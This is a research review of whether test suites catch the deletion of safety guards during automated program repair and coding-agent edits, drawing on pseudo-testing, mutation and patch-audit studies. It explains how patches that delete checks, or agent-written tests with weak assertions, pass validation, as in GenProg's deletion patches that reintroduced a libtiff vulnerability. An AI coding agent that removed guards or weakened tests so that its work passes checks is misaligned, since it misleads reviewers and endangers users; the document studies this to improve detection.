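# Whether Test Suites Detect the Removal of Safety-Relevant Code in Automated Program Modification

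## What does a passing test suite show about a code change?

Automated program modification is the use of software to change other software. Tools that do this usually decide whether to keep a change by running the program's test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and check the result. If every test passes, the tool keeps the change or sends it to a human reviewer. But the suite checks only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and much of the code that keeps a program safe acts only in rare situations.

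Safety-relevant code is meant to prevent or report harm. Examples include input validation, access checks, limits, error handling, locking, and monitoring. A guard is a single check that blocks or corrects an unsafe input or action. If a tool deletes a guard and no test fails, the program is less safe but its test results are as good as before.

A program repair tool starts from a bug and some tests that fail because of it. It locates suspicious code, generates candidate patches and runs the available tests on each. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) calls these steps fault localization, patch generation and patch validation.

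Genetic improvement starts with a working program and searches over edits to it for a version that scores better on a chosen measure, such as speed, memory use or power consumption. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues, 2024), a keynote outline from Meta, describes the approach as generate-and-test, meaning that the tool produces many candidates and tests whether each one meets the criteria for improvement.

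A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a repository, runs commands and tests, and submits a change. It may write some of those tests itself. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that such tests can be based on the same misreading of the task that produced a bad patch.

### What a test checks

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, splits a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which determines whether the output is right. The review's running example is a function that should return true for leap years. Suppose it returns false for 1900. The oracle can check that answer only if it is given the fact that 1900 is not a leap year, even though 1900 is divisible by 4. A programmer usually supplies this knowledge as an assertion, a line that makes the test fail unless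 the output matches a stated value.

Functional tests check that a program does what its users ask, while security tests check that it blocks or contains a specific unsafe input or action.

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they execute, counting the true and false sides of each `if` separately. Neither measures what the oracle checks, so a suite can reach 100% coverage while checking very little.

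Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, describe a method in a widely used Java library that is documented to return an empty array, and to return the same array object on every call. The only test the developers wrote executes the whole method but checks only that the array is empty. The test would still pass if a code change made the method return a new empty array on each call.

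Paul and Holmes then looked for such gaps in ten popular Java libraries, using a language model to extract 20,729 expected behaviours from the code and its documentation and match them to existing tests. They estimate that at least 17.5% of the behaviours had no test validating them, and most of the untested ones were in methods with over 90% line coverage. One untested behaviour was a guard that reduces an array index to the array's length when a caller passes a larger one. The estimate relies on the model to match behaviours to tests correctly, so the researchers checked samples by hand. They judged that about 71% of the flagged gaps were real and discounted the estimate accordingly.

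### The acceptance rule

Write $P$ for the original program, $P'$ for the modified one and $T$ for the test suite. The rule that these tools apply is

$$\text{accept } P' \iff \forall t \in T:\ P' \text{ passes } t.$$

A change that satisfies the rule is a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. A safety property $\varphi$ makes a different kind of demand:

$$P' \text{ satisfies } \varphi \iff \forall x \in X:\ \varphi(x, P'(x)),$$

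where $X$ is the set of all inputs that the program can receive. $T$ is finite, and in practice small. $X$ is usually far too large to try out.

Suppose an infusion pump's software uses the line `dose = min(requested, 50)` to keep the dose from ever exceeding 50 units. Three functional tests, which execute every line, request 5, 10 and 20 units and assert that the dose equals the request. If a tool replaces the line with `dose = requested`, all three tests still pass. A test that requests exactly 50 units would also pass, because the cap leaves 50 unchanged. Only a test that requests more than 50 can fail. If the program stores the request as an ordinary signed 32-bit integer, the two versions give different doses for more than two billion possible requests, none of which are in the suite.

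Coverage does not reveal that the cap is untested because the cap has no visible branch. If the programmer had written `if requested > 50: dose = 50`, the same three tests would have left one line unexecuted and one branch untaken, and a coverage report would have shown both. Whether coverage reveals an untested guard therefore depends partly on how the guard is written.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) states that "a pass establishes only those tested properties". More tests help. Wu and colleagues note that, for a fixed set of candidate patches, adding tests that must all pass can shrink the accepted set but never enlarge it. But no finite number of tests can guarantee the safety property unless they cover every input in $X$ or someone supplies an argument that covers the untested inputs.

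The rule depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the tests encode the requirement at all. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, but still break a domain rule that isn't written in the repository. The pump's limit could be such a rule, known to the pharmacist but not recorded in any file that a coding agent can read.

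The other assumption is that each verdict is right. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes a test's actual result from its expected result, written $\mathrm{Oracle}_R(t)$ for test $t$ on revision $R$ of the program. Suppose a coding agent deletes the cap and adds a test asserting that a request of 80 yields a dose of 80. That test passes on $P'$ when it should fail. Results are also sometimes recorded incorrectly. In one audit that Wu and colleagues review, researchers repaired the software that reads test logs for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and the repairs alone changed the recorded outcome of 79 patches.

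A pass is still evidence that a change is correct. *The Art of Repair* (2025), a study of patches from 12 language models, reports a manual inspection of 3,298 plausible patches, meaning patches that passed the available tests. Of these, 3,167 were correct and 131, about 4%, passed without fixing the bug. Wu and colleagues cite a higher figure from an audit of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which 68 of 877 plausible patches, nearly 8%, failed when the auditors ran all the tests written by the projects' developers. These percentages measure overall correctness and can't be used as the rate at which tests miss a removed guard, because guards make up only part of a program and tests exercise them unusually badly.

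### Four conditions for detecting a deletion

Testing researchers explain why by breaking detection into steps. Their standard account, the RIPR model, has four: reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. *FLIMs* (2025) traces it to an older scheme called PIE. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, adapted the model to deleted code. A test detects a deletion only if all of the following hold:

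1. **Reach.** The test executes the place where the deleted code used to be.
2. **Infect.** The program's state just after that place differs from the state that the original code would have produced.
3. **Expose.** The difference travels to something that the test can observe, such as a returned value.
4. **Assert.** The oracle checks that value.

For simple code, one can write the conditions as formulas. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) does this for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, $A$ and $B$. Mutation testing measures a test suite by making small deliberate changes to the program and counting how many the tests detect. For one such change to this function, reachability is always true, infection requires $A \neq B$, and propagation requires $B \geq A$, so a test detects the change only when $B > A$. A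 tester who tried only pairs in which $B$ is smaller would miss the fault.

The same conditions apply to the pump. Every test reaches the line. Infection requires a request $r$ for which $\min(r, 50) \neq r$, which means $r > 50$. If the function returns the dose directly, infection leads to exposure, and the test then needs only an assertion that compares the dose with 50.

Tests typically miss a deleted guard because the deletion doesn't cause infection. A guard changes nothing on a safe input: a cap returns the number it received, a sanitizer returns clean text as it was, and a permission check lets the authorized user through. The program therefore behaves identically with or without the guard on every safe input, and functional tests contain mostly safe inputs. Deleting most other code does change how the program behaves on safe inputs. For example, if a tool deleted the pump's conversion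 from milligrams to millilitres, practically any test with an assertion on the volume would fail.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined 312 cases from 15 open-source Java projects in which they had emptied a method's body, or replaced it with a fixed return value, without making any test fail. In 114 cases (37%), the tests ran the altered method, but its state never differed from the original's. For example, four methods in the j2html project sanitize fields if necessary, but the only test that executed them used input that needed no sanitizing. Another example was a method whose only action is to throw an exception when a search has found more than one match, which never happened in the tests.

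In 115 of the remaining cases, the difference never reached the test code, and in the other 83 it did but no assertion detected it. The researchers did not count guards separately, so the 37% is not a rate for guards. The claim that guards fail mainly at infection rests on the argument above and on examples such as j2html. All 312 cases were deletions that the tests had missed, so they explain why deletions go unnoticed but not how often, which other experiments have measured.

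Tests seldom trigger error checks, which limits their ability to detect a check's removal. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, monitored the test suites of 25 Python systems as they ran. Python's calendar module has a function, `monthrange`, that raises an error unless the month is between 1 and 12. The suite calls it 221 times, but only 3 of those calls use an invalid month. The other 218 would behave the same without the check, so only those 3 can detect its removal. Among all methods that raised an exception at least once during testing, the median method did so in one in ten calls, and a quarter of the methods did so in at most one in a hundred. Exceptions are an imperfect proxy for error checks, since some Python code raises them in normal operation.

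Tests that AI systems write can also miss removed code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task that replaces the whole body of a mail-handling function with `return 0` to check whether the agent's tests fail. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages that the program had already seen, and asserted that the result was 0, the number of calls was 0 and two messages remained. The stubbed function satisfies all three assertions. *SWE Atlas* attributes the general pattern to weak assertions, but the choice of scenario matters as much here, because the working function also has nothing to do when there are no new messages. The reference solution used unread messages, where the program has to mark something as read, so its assertions fail on the stubbed function.

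### Random inputs, masking and weak oracles

One might hope to reach the unsafe inputs by chance. Suppose a generator produces random requests for the pump and 1% of them exceed 50. If the draws are independent, the chance that 100 tests all miss the deleted cap is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If one request in a hundred exceeds the 50-unit cap, it takes 299 random tests to bring the chance of missing the cap's deletion below 5%. If only one in a thousand exceeds it, 100 tests miss the deletion about 90% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every test above 50 units checks whether the cap was enforced. A test that requests 80 units and asserts only that the pump starts will pass with or without the cap.

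Some tests in real suites check too little to detect the removal of code they run. Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe one in jcodemodel, a library that generates Java code. The test adds an annotation to a package and then checks only that the resulting code is syntactically valid, so it still passes when the body of the annotation method is replaced with `return null`.

A test can fail to expose a change even when its input is well chosen. In the command-line library commons-cli, Vera-Pérez and colleagues made the function that recognizes long option names always return false. On one call in the tests it should have returned true, but the calling code then checked whether the text was a short option, found that it was, and continued as before. Safety-relevant code is prone to this kind of masking because careful engineers install more than one guard. If the pump's motor driver also enforces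 a limit of 50, a request for 80 units delivers 50 whether or not the software cap is there. A test of the delivered amount fails only when both limits are gone, so detecting the loss of one requires testing each limit separately.

### Removed, missing and inadequate guards

A program can lack protection for different reasons, which studies of automated modification often count together. *CWE-693*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses run by the American non-profit MITRE, distinguishes three. A protection mechanism is "missing" when the application defines none against some class of attack. It is "insufficient" when it stops some attacks but not all those it is meant to stop. It is "ignored" when the product has a working mechanism but the developer has not applied it on some path through the code.

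None of these describes a working guard that an edit removed. Another entry in the catalogue, MITRE's *Compiler Optimization Removal or Modification of Security-critical Code*, does cover one version of this, in which an optimizing compiler removes or alters a protection that a developer wrote.

In the pump's code, deleting `min(requested, 50)` removes a guard. Adding an emergency-dose function without a cap leaves a guard missing, even if the old cap could have been reused. Capping the emergency dose at 500 when patients can tolerate 50 makes the guard inadequate. A patient could receive the same overdose in each case, but the errors differ and are found in different ways.

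*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes a real case of a missing guard. A coding agent wrote a new logging function that copied messages straight into the output. The function handled ordinary messages correctly, but it also kept line breaks inside messages, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Because the function was new, the agent had not deleted a guard from an earlier, safe version.

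Coding agents also break things that worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that handled chains of successive requests on a repository. For every model, the most common first failure in a chain was a regression, meaning the agent carried out the request but broke behaviour it was not asked to change. Regressions made up 37–55% of first failures, depending on the model. Protected tests, which check behaviour that should have stayed intact, failed at 1,251 places. At 1,111 of them, the failing test was a hidden test from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own previous work. These counts cover all kinds of behaviour and do not separate out guards.

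When a change removes a guard, the old program is evidence of what the new one should do. Given a request of 80, $P$ returns 50 and $P'$ returns 80, so comparing them reveals the loss even if nobody has written the limit down. Proofs that two versions behave alike extend the comparison beyond single inputs. If the guard never existed, $P$ can't provide this evidence, so somebody has to supply a specification, a statement of what the program must do or must never do that is precise enough to check code against.

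The same comparison helps explain why an agent's patch fails a security test, since the failure alone does not establish that the patch removed anything. If $P$ passes the test and $P'$ fails it, the change removed or weakened an existing protection. If both fail, the vulnerability predates the change. If the test exercises a feature that $P$ never had, the new code's guard is missing or inadequate.

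## How often can code, and safety checks in particular, be deleted with every test still passing?

To measure how often tests miss a removal, researchers delete one piece of a working program, run the tests, restore the piece and repeat with the next. A deletion survives if every test still passes. Code is pseudo-tested if the tests execute it but none detects its removal. Code that no test executes also survives deletion, but most of these experiments leave it out of their rates.

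### Emptying whole methods

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) uses a small class that stores a number to illustrate the problem. One method adds to the number and another returns whether it is even. The only test adds 6 to 0 and asserts that the result is even. This test executes every line and branch, but it would still pass if the `add` method did nothing, because 0 is also even.

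The researchers then looked for such methods in 14 open-source Java projects. Their tool recorded which tests execute which methods, then removed the body of one method at a time and reran the tests that execute that method, a technique called extreme mutation. If a method had to return a number, a truth value or text, the tool made it return first one constant and then another, such as 0 and 1, in case one was the right answer. Such a method counted as pseudo-tested only if no test failed with either constant. The tool skipped constructors and one-line methods that only read or set a field.

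Six of the projects were libraries with unit tests, which call small parts of the code directly. On average, 11% of the methods that these tests executed were pseudo-tested. The other eight were complete systems, for which the researchers used only system tests. These run much of the program at once and compare an end result, such as a report or a log file, with the expected one. On average, 35% of the methods that the system tests executed were pseudo-tested, and individual systems ranged from 6% to 71%. A likely reason for the higher average is that a system test executes many methods to produce one output, and many of them barely affect the part that the test checks.

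The libraries and the systems are different programs, so some of the gap may come from the code rather than the tests. The researchers also ignored any unit tests the systems had, so these figures may well understate how many deletions the systems' full test suites detect.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a different tool on 21 Java projects. Of the 28,808 executed methods they analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. The rate ranged from 1% to 46% across projects and was about 7% or lower in 14 of them. The highest rate was in scifio, a library for scientific image files, and came mostly from one class that writes metadata into medical images. That class contained 62 of the project's 72 pseudo-tested methods, and no test checked that the metadata was present.

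### Deleting single statements

A test that checks only one of a method's effects may fail when the whole method is deleted but pass when statements that don't contribute to that effect are deleted. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, therefore deleted individual statements as well as whole methods. They studied 27 Java projects: four widely used Apache Commons libraries and 23 projects chosen at random from Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages. Their tool wraps each statement in a switch that can turn it off, so the program still compiles.

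The tests executed 50,178 statements, of which 722 (1.4%) were pseudo-tested. Extreme mutation alone would have missed nearly half of the 722, because they were in methods whose complete removal the tests detected.

In the same projects, the tests missed the removal of 578 of 7,163 executed methods (8%), a higher rate than for single statements. One possible reason is that removing part of a method often makes the program crash, whereas removing all of it can leave a program that still runs but does less. In an extreme case, Vera-Pérez and colleagues made 69 small changes inside one method of jsoup, a library that processes web pages, and the tests detected every one because the program crashed. When they removed the method's whole body, no test failed.

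| Study | What was deleted | Projects | Pseudo-tested share of executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niedermayr and colleagues | Method bodies, unit tests | 6 | 11% (average of projects) |
| Niedermayr and colleagues | Method bodies, system tests | 8 | 35% (average of projects) |
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | Method bodies | 21 | 9% (all methods pooled) |
| Maton and colleagues | Method bodies | 27 | 8% (all methods pooled) |
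| Maton and colleagues | Single statements | 27 | 1.4% (all statements pooled) |

The method rates are not strictly comparable. For example, Maton and colleagues used a looser rule than the earlier studies, counting a method as pseudo-tested if the tests missed even one of the constants.

These rates cover only code that the tests execute, but statements that no test executes can also be deleted without causing a failure. Maton and colleagues counted 16,634 of these. Adding the 722 pseudo-tested statements gives 17,356 of 66,812, or 26%, that someone could delete one at a time with every test still passing. The share is 13% in the four Apache libraries and 70% in the randomly chosen projects. One large, poorly tested project contributes more than half of the second group's total, but without it the share is still 64%. This combined share is the more relevant measure for a tool that accepts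 any change that passes the tests, because the tool would accept the deletion of either kind of statement.

### Why the tests still pass

Maton and colleagues examined 119 pseudo-tested statements by hand, all from methods whose complete removal the tests had detected. They set aside 27, which were errors by their tool, deletions that changed nothing, or statements for tasks such as logging. They sorted the other 92 by cause:

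- For 70 statements, no assertion was responsible for checking what the statement did.
- For 9, no test was designed to exercise the statement. Six of these were `if` statements whose condition was never true in any test.
- For 7, an assertion checked only part of the relevant output.
- For 6, the test expected an exception and passed even when the exception came from the wrong place.

These are not general proportions, because the sample was not random and a single method can contribute many statements. One text-encoding method had 23 pseudo-tested statements.

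For several of the deletions that tests missed in these studies, the test's assertion runs only if the guard acts. For example, a decoder in the commons-codec library throws an exception when it receives malformed text. One test supplies malformed text, catches the exception and checks its type. If someone deletes the statement that throws the exception, the check never runs and the test passes.

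Vera-Pérez and colleagues found the same mistake in commons-collections, where six methods exist only to reject unsupported operations by throwing an exception. The tests caught the exceptions but did not fail when none was thrown. A more serious example was the `prepareSocket` method in Amazon's software development kit for its cloud services. It sets which versions of the TLS encryption protocol a connection may use. The tests gave it a fake connection and put the assertion inside the fake's protocol-setting function. When the researchers emptied `prepareSocket`, nothing called that function, so the assertion never ran and the tests still passed. Developers of both projects accepted corrected tests.

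A deletion that no test detects can also be harmless. In sat4j, a program for solving logical problems, 68 tests executed a method called `learn`, and all of them passed without it. The method makes the solver faster, and the test problems had the same answers either way. The lead developer still considered this a serious gap and added a harder problem where the method made a visible difference.

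To find out how many such gaps matter, Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects. The developers thought 30 were worth the effort of more testing. They dismissed the others for reasons such as the code being trivial, automatically generated, rarely used, or used only to format debugging messages.

However, these judgements depend on what the developers value, and safety-relevant code can look unimportant by the same standards. Maton and colleagues treated logging as not worth testing, which is reasonable for a debugging message but not for a record of failed logins.

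### Is deletion a good way to find unchecked code?

Dynamic slicing can also find code that tests run but do not check. It traces backwards from each assertion to the statements that influenced its result. Observational slicing keeps deleting lines as long as a chosen value stays the same. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, compared both techniques with single-statement deletion on 30 Java classes from six projects.

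The researchers judged each method by the mutation score of the statements it flagged. This score is the share of deliberate changes to those statements that the tests detect, so a low score suggests that the method found weakly tested code. The median score was 0.32 for statement deletion, 0.50 for observational slicing and 0.76 for dynamic slicing. Statement deletion was also the fastest, with a median time of 20 seconds, compared with about four and a half minutes for dynamic slicing and more than an hour and a half for observational slicing.

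An example the researchers constructed shows how the choice of method affects whether a guard counts as checked. A function builds XML, a text format that labels data with tags, and begins with a guard that rejects an empty tag name. The only test uses a valid name and asserts that the result contains the right closing tag. Dynamic slicing counts the guard as checked because the program had to pass through it to reach the result. Deleting the guard leaves the test passing, which correctly shows that the test would not detect its loss.

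### Pseudo-tested guards

The method-deletion studies include examples of pseudo-tested guards but do not report how often tests miss the deletion of a guard. Niedermayr and colleagues sorted their pseudo-tested methods by name into categories, including validation (such as `checkIndex` and `validateParam`) and monitoring. They rated both as low severity because such methods do not significantly influence how the program runs. That may be true when inputs are valid, but guards exist to handle invalid ones. In 11 of the 14 projects, more than half of the pseudo-tested methods were of medium or high severity, a count that excludes validation methods.

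The developers of AuthzForce, an engine that evaluates access-control policies, took the opposite view when they reviewed their pseudo-tested methods with Vera-Pérez and colleagues. They wanted precise tests even for very simple methods that check preconditions. One such method, `checkNumberOfArgs`, throws an exception if a function receives too few arguments. Six tests executed it, but all supplied enough arguments, so they still passed when the researchers removed its body.

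The researchers also made five small changes inside this method, and the tests detected two of them. Both made the guard throw an exception on valid input. The tests therefore failed when the guard became too strict but passed when it was removed. Functional tests probably have this bias in general, because they mostly use safe inputs. An automated tool that relies on them may remove a guard without causing any test to fail.

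### Mutation operators aimed at security

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of deliberate change to code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The usual operators rarely change `throw` statements, which many Java guards use to reject an input. The projects that Maton and colleagues studied had 1,997 `throw` statements, but PIT, a popular mutation testing tool, made only 82 changes to them with its default operators. A suite can therefore get a good mutation score even if its tests would not notice that a guard's `throw` had been deleted.

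Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, reviews several operators that other researchers have designed for this purpose. Kumar and colleagues delete `throw` statements, Ji and colleagues delete error-handling blocks, and Martin and Xie alter access-control policies, the rules that determine who may do what. Loise and colleagues introduced 15 security-aware operators for Java and found that standard operators were unlikely to produce comparable vulnerabilities. The operators alone do not show how often ordinary test suites miss a removed guard.

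Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, tried to imitate real vulnerabilities without writing a rule for each kind. They took 45 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, each with its fix and at least one test that fails on the vulnerable version. A language model then changed the fixed code by replacing one token at a time, such as a variable name or an operator. A changed program mimics a vulnerability if it fails exactly the same tests as the vulnerable version.

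In one project, the fix was a guard that rejects web addresses containing `.` or `..`, because an attacker could use them to reach restricted resources. The model changed which variable the guard examines, which brought back the original vulnerability even though the guard was still in the code and looked much the same. Other single-token changes had similar effects. In total, 3.9% of the changed programs mimicked a vulnerability, and they reproduced 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities.

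The experiment can't show how often ordinary tests detect such changes, because its suites already included tests that expose each vulnerability. But by definition, a program that mimics a vulnerability fails only the tests that expose that vulnerability, so it would pass a suite that lacked those tests. An overall mutation score can also mislead, because so few of the changes mimic vulnerabilities. A suite that missed all of those but detected every other change would still score about 96%.

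### Deleting a verifier's refusals

Hill measured how often tests detect the removal of guards from a verifier he wrote, a program whose main job is to refuse bad input. The verifier receives a bundle of files supporting some claimed results, and checks that the files are intact and that the claimed numbers match the evidence. Whenever it finds a problem, it adds a reason to a list of failures. Hill calls each statement that does this a refusal site, and the original version had 112.

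He replaced these refusal statements one at a time with an instruction that does nothing. A deletion counted as detected if any of the 114 unit tests failed, if the verifier stopped accepting a valid bundle, or if it stopped refusing any of 16 bundles he had tampered with. The tests missed 75 of the 112 deletions (67%).

Hill had made the 16 tampered bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse bad input, but on their own they detected only 10 of the 112 deletions. They could not have detected more than 16, because each bundle can detect at most one deletion. A bundle that triggers a single refusal detects the deletion of that refusal, but if it triggers two, deleting either one leaves the other to refuse the bundle. Detecting the deletion of every refusal therefore requires at least one tampered bundle per refusal.

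Hill had also found four defects in the verifier by hand. Three involved refusals whose deletion the tests had missed. The fourth was a missing guard, which a deletion experiment can't find because there is nothing to delete. He fixed all four and added a tampered bundle to test each fix. The fixes added seven refusals, and the tests now detected 39 of 119 deletions. The count for the original 112 refusals was still 37, so testing for the known defects had not improved detection for the other guards. The tests also missed the deletion of five of the seven new refusals.

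Hill then added 75 tests, one for each refusal whose deletion had gone undetected in the original version, and the number of detected deletions rose to 112 of 119. He acknowledges that much of this gain was guaranteed, because each new test was designed to fail if its refusal was deleted. The tests eventually detected every deletion he scored, but the detection rate fell to 97% when a new feature added twelve refusals, which suggests that the problem returns as a program grows.

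Hill's first run after the fixes reported that the tests had detected all 119 deletions. This result was invalid because two tests were already failing before he deleted anything, which made every deletion look detected. A deletion experiment is valid only if the unmodified program passes all its tests first.

The 67% comes from a preprint about one program by Hill, who also wrote the program's tests and designed the experiment. Some of the 75 missed refusals may have been unreachable or redundant, in which case deleting them did no harm. Hill did not check them individually at that stage. In a later version, he found inputs that triggered every refusal except three he had excluded as unreachable, which suggests that most of the 75 were real gaps in the tests.

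### Comparing guards with other code

Vera-Pérez and colleagues' 9% counts only methods that the tests executed. Hill's 67% is a share of all refusals, and a refusal statement runs only when a test triggers that particular problem. The two figures therefore don't show that guards are seven times as easy to remove as methods. A closer comparison is the 26% of all statements in Maton and colleagues' projects that were either unexecuted or pseudo-tested. But that figure comes from other programs in another language, and it varied from 13% to 70% between the two groups of projects.

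None of these studies deletes both guards and other code from the same projects and compares how often the tests still pass. Maton and colleagues come closest, because they list by type the 350 pseudo-tested statements found in methods whose complete removal made tests fail. These make up 0.5% of all statements in the projects. The share is 0.8% for `throw` statements (16 of 1,997) and 0.3% for `if` statements (43 of 16,640). A typical guard is an `if` with a `throw` inside it, so the `throw` figure suggests that deleted guards go undetected more often than average, while the `if` figure suggests they do so less often.

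Both figures also have the wrong denominator, because they include statements that no test executed. Tests probably execute a smaller share of `throw` statements than of most other statements, since they seldom trigger errors. If tests execute half of the `throw` statements, 1.6% of those executed are pseudo-tested, and if they execute a tenth, 8% are. But these estimates are based on only 16 cases, which may come from a handful of methods, and not every `throw` belongs to a guard.

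The evidence shows that guards can be deleted unnoticed even from projects with extensive tests. Functional tests rarely trigger guards, so deleting a guard probably goes undetected more often than deleting other code, but no one has measured how much more often. To measure this, researchers would have to label the guards in a set of projects, delete them and other pieces of code of similar size, and count both the deletions missed because no test executes the code and those missed because no test checks it.

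## What did test-guided program repair delete?

In the deletion experiments, researchers removed code on purpose to measure how well tests detected its removal. The program repair tools of the early 2010s also removed a great deal of code, because deletion was often the easiest way to make a failing test pass. These tools are now little used, since coding agents built on language models have taken over much of their work. But researchers examined many of the old patches individually and determined what each had done to the program.

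### How GenProg searches for a patch

Most of these tools used generate-and-validate repair: they produced many candidate patches and kept those that passed the tests. A pioneering example was GenProg, which Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *GenProg* (2012). It needs the source code of a faulty program, a test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that pass. It then works as follows:

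1. GenProg records which statements each test executes. A statement that only the failing test executes gets a weight of 1. One that a passing test also executes gets a much lower weight, such as 0.01. GenProg never changes statements that the failing test does not execute.
2. It creates a set of altered programs by editing statements, choosing those with high weights more often. Each edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or swaps two statements. The three kinds of edit are equally likely, and none of them writes new code.
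3. It runs the tests on each altered program and scores it by how many it passes.
4. It combines parts of the high-scoring programs, edits them again and repeats the process until one program passes every test or the time runs out.
5. It strips out any edits that the successful program does not need.

Le Goues and colleagues illustrate this with a small web server. A browser that sends data to the server includes the data's length in the request. The server uses that number without checking it, so an attacker can send a negative length, overflow the server's memory and take control of it. One test sends such a request and checks that the server is still running. A second test fetches an ordinary page and compares it with the expected text. GenProg's repair copies a length check from another function in the same program.

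A server that ignored all requests would also survive the attack, but it would fail the second test. Neither test checks that the server can still receive data from an honest user, so a patch that deleted the data-receiving code would pass both. Le Goues and colleagues used more tests in practice, but GenProg's weights generally make this kind of patch more likely. They concentrate edits on statements that no passing test executes, and deleting those statements can't make any of those tests fail.

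### The 2015 audit

GenProg's developers assembled a benchmark of 105 bugs in C programs and reported that it fixed 55 of them. AE, a similar tool, reportedly fixed 54 of the same bugs. A third tool, RSRepair, reportedly fixed all 24 that its developers tried.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these claims in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They ran the patched programs on the test inputs and counted a patch as plausible only if every output was correct. They then judged whether each plausible patch fixed the bug and whether it was equivalent to a single deletion, meaning the removal of one statement or block, or the insertion of one `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it.

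| Tool | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs correctly fixed | Patches examined | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Plausible patches equivalent to a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 2 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 2 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 3 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

About two-thirds of the patches produced wrong output on at least one of the inputs that the tools had used to accept them. They were accepted because the test scripts were weak. Many checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, which usually signals success. For libtiff, a library that handles TIFF images, 73 of the 78 scripts did not check the output at all. For the PHP language, the testing script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a broken PHP could report that it had passed. Qi and colleagues' conference slides show a patch that passed this way, `main(){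 exit(0); }`, which does nothing except report success.

Better scripts would have rejected those patches, but the plausible patches had properly passed their tests. Only 12 of the 181 plausible patches were correct, and 163 (90%) were equivalent to a deletion. Some bugs had many patches, but counting by bug gives a similar result. For 14 of the 18 bugs with plausible GenProg patches, every such patch was equivalent to a deletion. The same was true for 8 of 10 bugs with RSRepair and 22 of 27 with AE.

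These patches were far less reliable than the language models' patches in *The Art of Repair*, of which 96% of the plausible ones were correct. The benchmarks and tests differ, but so do the candidates that the tools generate. Let $c$ be the share of a tool's candidate patches that are correct, and $w$ the share that are wrong but pass every test. If the tests never reject a correct patch, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

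$$\frac{c}{c+w}.$$

A tool that rarely generates a correct candidate has a very small $c$, so most of the patches it outputs can be wrong even when $w$ is small. If $c$ is zero, every patch that passes is wrong, however good the tests are.

GenProg seems to have been close to this extreme. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It generated 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it generated none. The stronger tests reduced $w$ but could not raise $c$. One likely reason is that GenProg can only delete and rearrange existing statements. Another repair tool, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches.

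### Safety checks that the patches removed

One of the bugs was in a libtiff guard against integer overflow, which occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it and the program stores a wrong value. If the program uses that value to decide how much memory to reserve, it may reserve too little and then write past the end. The guard was coded incorrectly and was triggered in one test when it shouldn't have been, and no test contained an input that should have triggered it.

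The generated patches removed the guard and passed every test. Removing it brought back CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that lets a remote attacker run code of their choice.

The infusion pump example illustrates why a repair tool would do this. If the programmer had typed `min(requested, 5)` instead of `min(requested, 50)`, the tests that request 10 and 20 units would fail. Changing the 5 to 50 would make them pass, but so would deleting the cap, and a tool that can only delete or copy whole statements may be unable to change the number.

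GenProg's weights can also direct edits to a guard of this kind. If a guard's refusal statement runs only when the guard wrongly rejects a test input, only the failing test executes it, and the statement gets the maximum weight of 1. Vera-Pérez and colleagues had found tests that failed when a guard became too strict but passed when it was removed. A repair tool using such tests would treat an overly strict guard as a bug and count deleting it as a fix.

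Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in fbc, a compiler for the BASIC language. The compiler had an overly strict guard against buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for some data. The patches removed the guard and made the overflow possible.

Other patches disabled ordinary features. One left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files. In several cases, only the failing test exercised the buggy feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without making any others fail.

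Some removals arguably helped. The patches removed a check that stopped the web server lighttpd from starting if its configuration file contained a setting it didn't recognize. Qi and colleagues compare this to the common practice of switching off assertions in released software. But an unrecognized setting could be a misspelled security option, in which case it is safer for the server not to start.

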